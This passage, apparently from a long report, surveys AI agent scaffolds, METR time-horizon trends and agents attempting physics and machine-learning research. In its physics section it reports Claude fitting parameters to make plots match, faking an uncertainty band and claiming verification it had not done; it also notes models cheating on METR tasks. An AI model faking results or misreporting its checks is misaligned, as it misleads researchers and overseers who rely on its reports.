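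Both tests used tasks with known solutions. Several agents might help more on an open problem, where the main difficulty is deciding which approach to try. Dang and colleagues' equal-token test suggests the way agents divide the work also matters. Having a fresh solver test a doubtful lemma seems to help more than using the same number of tokens on further attempts at the whole proof. A direct test would run one agent and a group of agents on the same hard problems with the same budget, and repeat each run many times.

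### What follow-up messages add

A scaffold can also send the kind of message that people use to steer a model. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, tested which messages help. They gave four models 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, programming and mathematics, and continued each conversation for 12 turns. Some follow-ups were vague, such as "improve it", and others asked for something specific, such as faster code or more detail on each step.

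In programming, the stronger models did best on their first answer. Claude Sonnet 4 began with a pass rate of up to 90%, but the stronger models' rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. The test design was unusually harsh, which weakens this result as evidence against repeated prompting. After the first turn, the model saw only its previous answer and the new instruction, so it could easily lose track of what the code was supposed to do.

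In mathematics, the wording of the message made a large difference. The small model Llama-3.1-8B reached about 82% accuracy by the last turn when asked to elaborate on each step, compared with 34% when asked to "improve", 44% when asked to "make it better", and 22% when asked for an alternative method. The 82% figure may be unreliable, because the problems were of olympiad difficulty and another language model graded the answers.

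The most successful message was the same for every problem, so a program could have sent it, as with Stappers's reminders to Claude. It is harder to decide whether to ask for more detail or for a different approach, because that depends on whether the current approach can work.

### Components that developers removed

Developers have removed instructions and tools as models improved, much as the Anthropic engineer did with the context resets described earlier. MathArena's prompts used to include the words "think step by step", which had helped models in 2022. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the phrase made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too soon, so they removed it from every prompt.

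MathArena had also built tools for its Lean tests to check proofs, search libraries and store lemmas. Models that run in a programming agent can instead edit Lean files and start the checker from the command line. This made the hand-built interface unnecessary, but the tests still use the checker. According to McAteer, Anthropic's Claude Code team deleted 80% of the product's standing instructions.

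Removing a component after a model upgrade can show that the new model works without it, but not that older models needed it. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, then without the command line, and then in a Claude Code release from a year earlier. Each version came within one task of the normal result on the 45 hard tasks. But they didn't repeat the tests with an older model, so the results don't show whether Opus 5 had made those features unnecessary or they had never mattered much for such tasks.

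In a study that Liu and Han summarise, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with the same model. Scores did not rise significantly, while token use nearly doubled. This supports the second explanation for at least some features. Some of what engineers add may be useless from the start, so removing it later would be a poor measure of progress in models.

### The same scaffold with stronger models

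Testing absorption properly requires running the same scaffold with models of different strengths. Hasan and colleagues did this on the 2026 IMO with AutoFyn, a scaffold they built. AutoFyn works in rounds, each starting with an empty context and a written record of findings from earlier rounds. Its specialised agents plan, write and review proofs, and it also searches for counterexamples to individual claims. The table compares AutoFyn with each model developer's own programming agent.

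| Model | Developer's agent (out of 42) | AutoFyn | Gain | Share of missing marks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0 | None were missing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 6.7 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 34% |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 11.3 | 53% |

The gain in marks shrinks towards zero for the strongest models, as the absorption argument predicts. But a model that already has 40 marks can gain at most two, and the gain doesn't shrink when measured as a share of the marks still missing. The contest was too easy to show whether a scaffold would still have helped Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on harder problems. ProofCouncil's narrow lead over Astra in October suggests that it might.

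The scores also compare whole agent deployments, which differed in running time, tools and access to information. Hasan and colleagues didn't isolate the cause of the gains. The three weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs, and no scaffold made up for the missing idea. Both stronger models got full marks on that problem in AutoFyn.

Gundlach and colleagues expect advanced scaffolds to stay as important as they are now, or become more so, as models improve. One reason is that developers can train a model inside their own scaffold, so that the two improve together. The evidence that models do better in their developer's scaffold is mixed. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, but neither METR nor Liu and Han found a clear advantage for Claude Code over other scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge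 that they can't tell from their data how the value of scaffolds changes over time.

MathArena has a clearer example of a weakness that training removed. One of its tests gives models plausible but false statements to prove, and marks them down if they claim to have succeeded. On the March 2026 version, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 34.8% when it ran in a loop, criticising and revising its proof, with at most three attempts in all. The same loop barely raised GLM 5.1's score. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra has since reached the top of that version's scale. On a harder version from August, it claimed no false proofs in 168 responses. It recognised the statement as false in 77 and admitted that it couldn't prove it in the other 91.

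A model that can detect its own failures needs less outside criticism, but it still needs other help from the scaffold, such as a way to keep long work within the context window. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent, which doesn't shorten the history, and 11 of 45 hard tasks outgrew the context window in a single run. The other scaffolds, which summarise the history, lost at most one task this way. They also failed most of those 11 tasks, so summarising rarely decided the result here, but it would matter much more for an open problem that takes days.

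The need for an outside check is clearest in formal mathematics. *AIProver* (2026) tests how well AI systems translate research mathematics into Lean with complete proofs. General models that answered in one turn completed almost none of the 771 items. Programming agents working over many turns completed about 23%, and a specialised Lean agent running GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44.5%. These groups didn't all use the same model, so the difference can't all be attributed to the scaffold. But an agent that can run Lean can find exactly where a proof fails and correct it before answering, while a model answering in one turn has to get every line right without that feedback.

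## Trends in task length, reasoning length and cost

Putting a date on the one-shot forecast requires extending a measured trend to models that don't exist yet. The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Other measurements cover how long models reason, what they can do without written reasoning, and how much a given level of performance costs.

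### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program grades each result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the AI agents. Each task typically has about four human attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. Each agent tries each task six times.

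METR fits a curve that relates an agent's success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the original version as

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and METR estimates α and β separately for each agent. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* that makes the right-hand side zero. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor that depends only on β, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the two horizons are 12 hours and 1.5 hours. Between them, the length of the task doubles three times and the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to even, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.63.

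The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, even at the 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

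### Time horizons from 2023 to 2026

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR's March 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, because that period includes the slower early years.

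The last row of the table comes from a newer suite with much longer tasks. METR introduced it in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

The essay *METR Time Horizons* had already calculated a growth rate of tenfold per year after the January update, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, and they can't keep doing so once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of their computation. The November figure shows no slowdown so far.

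Horizons at 80% success are much shorter than at 50%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated that the best public models of early 2026 had horizons of about 12 hours at 50% (range 5 to 61 hours) and about 1.5 hours at 80% (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). METR thought that companies' internal models had probably reached at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. Across the models that Metavert lists, the 50% horizon is four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon, and the gap isn't closing. If this still holds, Astra's 80% horizon is between 4 and 10 hours.

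### Too few long tasks

METR can estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time only if the agent fails enough of the tasks. By 2026 the best agents were solving most of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and in May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, advises against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the time a human would need for many of them is a guess.

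Small choices in the analysis also matter more now. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less, so the mistake had made growth look slightly too fast.

The human times are another source of error. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks in the older suite and had used an expert's value instead. In the November suite, according to Faisal, most of the human times are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) used the older data to test how much this uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

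ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks. If METR had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than the published trend. Cheating by models biases the results the other way. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the grading program had passed.

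Nguyen and Fithian also question whether multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is always equally hard. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for models, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. This therefore affects comparisons with models from 2023 and 2024 more than comparisons between recent ones. Nobody knows whether the relationship holds for tasks longer than any in the suite.

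### From seconds to days

The time a model spends reasoning is a separate trend. The table lists the working times from Noam Brown's slides, followed by three efforts from 2026.

| System | Date | Working time | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2024 | Seconds | One model |
| o3 | 2025 | Minutes | One model |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | Hours | Not disclosed |
| Claude on the zeta function | August 2026 | A day and a half | About 60 |
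| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run | September 2026 | 88 hours | About 10,000 |
| OpenAI's October results | October 2026 | Computation equal to about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro | Mostly one |

Models came to work much longer on each problem in the first year. The olympiad gives contestants 4.5 hours for each set of three problems. A model that used all of that time would have worked about 1,600 times as long as one that answered in ten seconds. Another increase of that size would mean waiting about ten months for an answer, so this growth can't continue for long.

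OpenAI's published figures give little sign that single agents have worked for longer since the summer of 2025. The open research problems solved in the October results took, on average, no more than about the time allowed for an olympiad paper. The longest runs have used many agents at once. This fits Brown's argument about waiting time.

Token counts are harder to compare because some are limits on a single call and others are amounts used. The limit was 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 128,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, while each October result used roughly 1 to 20 million. Writing 20 million tokens in three hours would require a rate of about 1,850 a second, much faster than a large model usually writes a single chain of thought. If the 20 million figure is right, even a "single agent" was probably running several chains in parallel.

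### Less reasoning for the same task

Models spend longer on new tasks partly because they need less computation for old ones, as happened with Deep Think on olympiad problems. A company can keep the savings or use the freed computation on problems that the previous model couldn't solve. If it does the latter, the average answer gets longer even though each problem takes less computation than before.

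Token counts can rise without reasoning becoming less efficient, and a falling count on an old benchmark doesn't mean that open problems will soon need only short answers. To separate changes in efficiency from changes in problem difficulty, researchers would have to give successive models the same problems and record how many tokens each model used on the ones it solved.

METR's researchers proposed in a research note of 5 December that models also differ in how much they gain from additional tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One model may stop making progress after 100,000 tokens, while another keeps finding errors and new approaches after a million. On a hard open problem, the second model could be far more useful even if both do equally well on short questions.

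### Answers without written reasoning

Some people use "single pass" to mean that a model answers without writing any reasoning first. Greenblatt measured this ability on fairly easy competition mathematics problems in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (December 2025), where "CoT" stands for chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. Greenblatt used Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long the problems take people, so the 3.5-minute figure is only approximate.

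With reasoning and tools, the same model had a horizon of about 5 hours on METR's software tasks. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap is clearly very large, and it is growing. The horizon for immediate answers doubles every nine months, which is about 2.5 times a year, compared with ten times a year for agents. At the slower rate, it would reach one hour around the end of 2028 and a month of expert work in 2034.

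Newer data may mean this trend has sped up. Before a model learns to reason, developers train it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Log-perplexity measures how badly the base model predicts. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The base model makes each prediction in one forward pass, without writing any reasoning, so log-perplexity is indirect evidence of what a single pass can do.

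OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Techkoll reports that the ratio ranges from four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend. Anthropic's figures, published on 4 December, also seem to show an acceleration in 2026, though a less obvious one.

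Two broad measures of capability, Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks and METR's own measure, show no such break. METR's researchers suggest this is because both let models use output tokens flexibly. A model can then score higher by making better use of its reasoning, even if its base model has hardly improved. Techkoll also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities but barely changed the loss.

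Predicting OpenAI's code is also quite different from solving a mathematics problem immediately, so repeating Greenblatt's test on models from late 2026 would be a much more direct check. However, even the strongest version of the forecast doesn't depend on immediate answers.

### The cost of a given level of performance

Some recent prices have fallen faster than the tenfold a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimate. The cost of a correct solution from a single public model fell between First Proof's June and October rounds at a rate equivalent to about ninetyfold a year. But the problems changed between rounds, and four months is a short period for estimating a yearly rate.

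Falling prices make expensive searches affordable to more people. If prices kept falling tenfold a year, the Navier–Stokes run, worth about $6.5 million at public prices, would cost $650,000 in the autumn of 2027, $65,000 a year later and $6,500 in 2029. A university department could then afford to try problems of that size without a special reason.

The price of a failed attempt falls at the same rate, so a budget that pays for one attempt today would pay for a hundred in two years. The extra attempts would still need checking, and published prices don't include the cost of that work.

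### When the horizon would reach a month and a year

If a horizon *H* doubles every *D* months, it reaches a target length *T* after *D* × log₂(*T*/*H*) months. Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, and the 80% horizon was an eighth of that, or 5 hours. A month of expert work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000. The 50% horizon must then double 2.06 times to reach a month and 5.64 times to reach a year. The 80% horizon must double 5.06 times to reach a month and 8.64 times to reach a year.

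| Doubling time | A month at 50% | A year at 50% | A month at 80% | A year at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months (half the current figure) | January 2027 | July 2027 | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| 3.6 months (current figure) | April 2027 | May 2028 | March 2028 | April 2029 |
| 5.4 months (half as long again) | August 2027 | March 2029 | December 2028 | August 2030 |
| 6.4 months (average since 2019) | October 2027 | September 2029 | June 2029 | May 2031 |

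At the current rate, all four dates fall before early 2030, the latest end of the forecast period. A change in the doubling time shifts later dates more. If it were one and a half times as long, models would reach month-long tasks at 50% success four months later and year-long tasks at 80% success 16 months later.

An error in the starting level matters less. If Astra's horizon were 2.3 times shorter than METR estimates, every date in the second row would be about four months later. Changing the ratio between the two horizons matters even less. With a ratio of four, the 80% dates would come 3.6 months earlier, and with a ratio of ten, about a month later.

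The later dates will be very hard to check, because timing four people on each of a hundred year-long tasks would take 400 years of expert work. METR will probably have to rely even more on estimated times, or on other measures of difficulty.

### Horizons on real research tasks

Unlike most ordinary work, METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's agents do on tasks that its own researchers delegate to them. The agents complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, less than a tenth of the working week that METR estimated for Astra.

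The investor Ramez Naam found an even larger gap at 80% success. Faisal gives Naam's estimates of the horizon on real tasks as about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that horizons extrapolated from METR's trend for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work followed the same trend from a lower starting point, a factor of 33 would delay every predicted date by about 18 months. Naam argues that the delay would be longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one.

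Part of this gap comes from the extrapolations. Naam uses one that puts the best 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, while METR's figure of a working week for Astra implies 4 to 10 hours. But even 4 hours is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

A precisely stated mathematical problem is closer to METR's tasks than to most office work, particularly if Lean can check the answer, so Naam's correction may be too large for mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has produced gains in coding and mathematics because software can check the solutions. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different levels, and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

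### Why open problems have no known length

METR can only time tasks that people finish, and it leaves failed attempts out of the average. When ErnestScribbler took the failures into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Every human attempt at an open problem has failed so far. We can't tell from the years people have spent on it how much longer they would have needed, and someone who happened to try the right approach might have finished in a week.

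Even when the human time is known, it can be a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a model, as June's First Proof round showed. Difficulty also depends on how the problem divides into parts. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Searching for the right idea can be similar. If a thousand approaches each take an hour to test and one of them works, a model with a horizon of a few hours can find the solution by trying them all, provided it can recognise success. A theory in which every part depends on the previous one may need a much longer horizon.

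## Everyday agent use and research that is hard to check

Agents mostly do ordinary work, mainly programming. Tests catch some of their mistakes, but no program can confirm that the result is what the user wanted. The companies that run these agents record how often people step in, across far more cases than any experiment could cover.

### How long agents run between messages

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, measured from when Claude starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, but the longest turns grew. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had passed 45 minutes, though it then fell somewhat as many new users joined.

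A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions. The table combines the two studies, which define experience differently.

| Measure | Less experienced | More experienced | How Anthropic defined experience |
|---|---|---|---|
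| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% | Under 50 sessions, against 750 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | About 10 sessions, against many more |
| Actions per prompt | About 5 | 12 | Skill at the task, as rated by Claude |
| Words of output per prompt | About 600 | 3,200 | Skill at the task, as rated by Claude |

Experienced users more often let Claude work without approving each action first, and they also interrupt it more, stepping in when something goes wrong. A new user who approves every action in advance has little reason to interrupt.

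OpenAI's Codex shows a similar pattern. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026) describes usage logs in which the agent started 87% of model calls itself. The median session had three turns and lasted just over four minutes, but a few very long sessions raised the mean to 63 minutes. In both products, then, people usually send two or three more messages after the first, though some of those messages start a new task rather than steer the current one.

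People are also delegating larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex users in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take a skilled human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. A model estimated those hours, and Vaughan (2026) notes that the paper doesn't report how accurate the estimates are. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Among OpenAI's own staff, the heaviest 1% of users accumulated at least 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock, which is more than anyone can follow step by step.

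### Why people step in less

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, and Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A more capable model would explain both changes, but staff may also have come to trust Claude more, or learned which tasks to give it and how to describe them.

The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each model release, which suggests that greater capability was only part of the cause. Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting.

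Task choice also affects the figures. Among outside developers using Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, people were involved in up to 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and up to 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and the people who set complex tasks may be the ones who already trust the agent, so the lower figure doesn't mean that complex work needs less supervision.

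Users who know more succeed more often, even on similar tasks. In the later study, Anthropic compared sessions that involved the same kind of work, of about the same value. Novices' sessions ended in success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. Experts may include guidance in their prompts that novices have to supply later or can't supply at all.

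The reasons for stopping suggest which messages a better model could make unnecessary. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of human interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude. When Claude stopped by itself, it was offering a choice between approaches 35% of the time and needed a password or other access 12% of the time. Better models should need fewer corrections, but they can't work out a password, and they can only guess which of two acceptable designs someone prefers. Ordinary work may therefore still require some human messages even if models stop making mistakes, though a precisely stated theorem leaves less for the user to clarify.

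### A physics paper with a supervisor

In *Vibe physics* (2026), Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, describes asking all the leading models to produce a complete research paper from one prompt. They all failed. He then spent the last two weeks of December 2025 supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through the same project. He gave it only text prompts and did not edit its files or paste in his own calculations.

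The project concerned collisions between electrons and their antiparticles, which produce a spray of other particles. A number called the C-parameter describes the shape of the spray, and theory predicts how often each value should occur. At one value, the Sudakov shoulder, the standard approximations break down. Correcting the prediction there requires a factorization formula, which splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. Schwartz chose the problem because it suited a second-year doctoral student and he was confident he could solve it himself.

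The work took 270 sessions, 51,248 messages, 110 drafts and 50 to 60 hours of Schwartz's time. That is around 15 messages a minute, so he can't have typed most of them. The total probably includes Claude's replies and the results of its tool calls.

After three days Claude had written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. When Schwartz read a later version closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. For one plot, it had left out a source of uncertainty it considered too large and then smoothed the curve. It also claimed to have verified results it hadn't checked, and some of its "verification" documents contained coefficients that were not in the paper.

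The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice at first and needed hours to confirm the problem. He then told Claude which part was wrong and asked for a new derivation. Claude corrected the formula and redid the calculations.

Without Schwartz, the result would have been a professional-looking paper with a wrong central formula and a faked uncertainty band. Readers could hardly have spotted these problems from the plot, because the corrected plot looks similar. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, and they found many mistakes, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

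In this project, Claude could automatically check its theory against a simulation, but this was less useful than Lean because Claude could adjust the theory until the two agreed. Schwartz had to ask for the field's standard tests, such as checking whether the new formula reduces to known results in simpler cases, and Claude carried out each one in about five minutes. A scaffold could request these tests too, but they might not have exposed the error in the central formula.

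Models have improved a lot since then, but Schwartz's plan contained 102 tasks. Even with GPT-6 Astra's 98% success rate on TheoPhysEval, a model would get all 102 right only about one time in eight if errors were independent. Giving a current model his original prompt would be an easy test, although the published paper may now be in its training data.

### A formula that was easy to test

Another physics result from the same winter needed much less correction. It concerned gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use a quantity called a scattering amplitude to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. A gluon has two possible spin orientations, called positive and negative helicity. Textbook arguments suggest that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon has negative helicity and the rest have positive helicity.

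OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes how physicists found an exception when the gluons' momenta satisfy a special alignment condition. They worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions were complicated and grew faster than exponentially with the number of gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.

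An internal version of GPT-5.2 with a scaffold then worked for about 12 hours and proved the formula. OpenAI reports that this second system reached the formula by itself. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), however, it proved the formula that GPT-5.2 Pro had already proposed, which would be an easier task. The physicists spent another week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

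The model contributed the central formula in the gluon problem, whereas Schwartz supervised Claude largely by finding its errors. But the gluon formula was also much easier to test. A wrong guess would probably have disagreed with one of the cases already calculated, and researchers could also check the formula against a standard relation that builds larger amplitudes from smaller ones. In this respect the problem resembled mathematics, so the model's success doesn't tell us much about research without such tests.

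People had also narrowed the problem considerably before the model started. In a review, Anthropic (2026) credits the physicists with identifying the problem and setting up the framework, and the model with the conjecture. The same physicists later used GPT-5.2 Pro to obtain a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity (OpenAI, *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons*).

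### Machine-learning research without supervision

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers can't be checked quickly. They took the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and graphics processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

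Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. An agent that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time, so two failures are weak evidence. The low scores are stronger evidence, since neither paper came close to acceptance.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, but gave no advice about the research questions.

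Poor scientific judgement caused most of the trouble. One agent was studying how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. It planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to design a detector for changes in the kind of data a model receives. After a few ideas failed in small tests, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this inference "a huge leap".

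An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended accepting the agents' work in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither tried a fundamentally different approach, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a dataset with real changes in it, but again made no new contribution.

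An experienced supervisor might have rescued either project with a few messages, for example by telling the agent to start again with better data. Such messages would count as steering because they concern the choice of approach. The experiment had no guided run, so we can't tell how much they would have helped.

The results also have a narrow scope. The organisers could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, and GPT-6 Astra came out after the experiment. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and several organisers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The organisers disclosed this and released the reviews and much of the supporting material.

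Agents do much better at AI research when they have a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat expert humans at making a small language model train faster and at using weak models to train stronger ones. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes an earlier test by much of the same team, in which an agent with a similar scaffold and an older Claude model built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store.

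Some AI-written papers have passed peer review, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. A 2025 workshop reviewed three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But acceptance depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the same papers to two committees, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

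Laboratory science has a further obstacle. Schwartz points out that Claude cannot find out what is in a human cell through computation alone, so someone has to measure it or build a machine that can. One prompt could start such a project, but the model would have to wait for the results and rely on the experiment having gone to plan.

### Why gradable work improves faster

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite the rejected papers as evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

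Training reasoning models with reinforcement learning would produce such a gap, because it strengthens whatever behaviour a grader rewards. If a grader accepts good work with probability *a* and bad work with probability *b*, then in a simple version of this method the average push towards good work is proportional to *a* − *b*. For a correctly stated theorem in Lean, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the push is as strong as possible. If a grader accepts 60% of good papers and 40% of bad ones, the push is a fifth as strong.

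More attempts can compensate for random grading errors, but not for bias. If the grader scores a polished wrong paper above a rough correct one, *b* is greater than *a*, and training makes the research worse. A bias towards good-looking results would encourage behaviour like Claude's faked plot, although Schwartz's account can't establish what caused it. Research is also slower to grade. A computer can check large numbers of proofs in a day, but Kirgis and colleagues write that experts take days to grade a single research project in depth.

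Training models to imitate people may not fill the gap either. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, attribute AI's uneven abilities to mental functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour, such as monitoring one's own thinking and switching flexibly between approaches. The agents lacked similar abilities when they misjudged their budgets and failed to start again. Published papers rarely describe the time researchers spent on failed ideas, so a model trained on papers gets little information about how researchers decide to give up on an idea.

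### Whether the gap will last

The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that a task becomes verifiable once a model can judge it well. Judging research is often easier than doing it, and the AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the experts found. If their judgements are reliable, developers can use them as rewards. Kirgis and colleagues recognise this possibility, but point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the same reviewers a mixture of strong and weak papers would test whether they can tell them apart.

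Progress in mathematics also supports this reply. A proof checker evaluates only the finished proof, not the choice of approach. Models trained on checkable problems have still become good at finding approaches, as the unit distance result shows. That skill may carry over to fields without a proof checker. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) had already argued in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that ordinary research and engineering would overcome most of the remaining obstacles to human-level AI.

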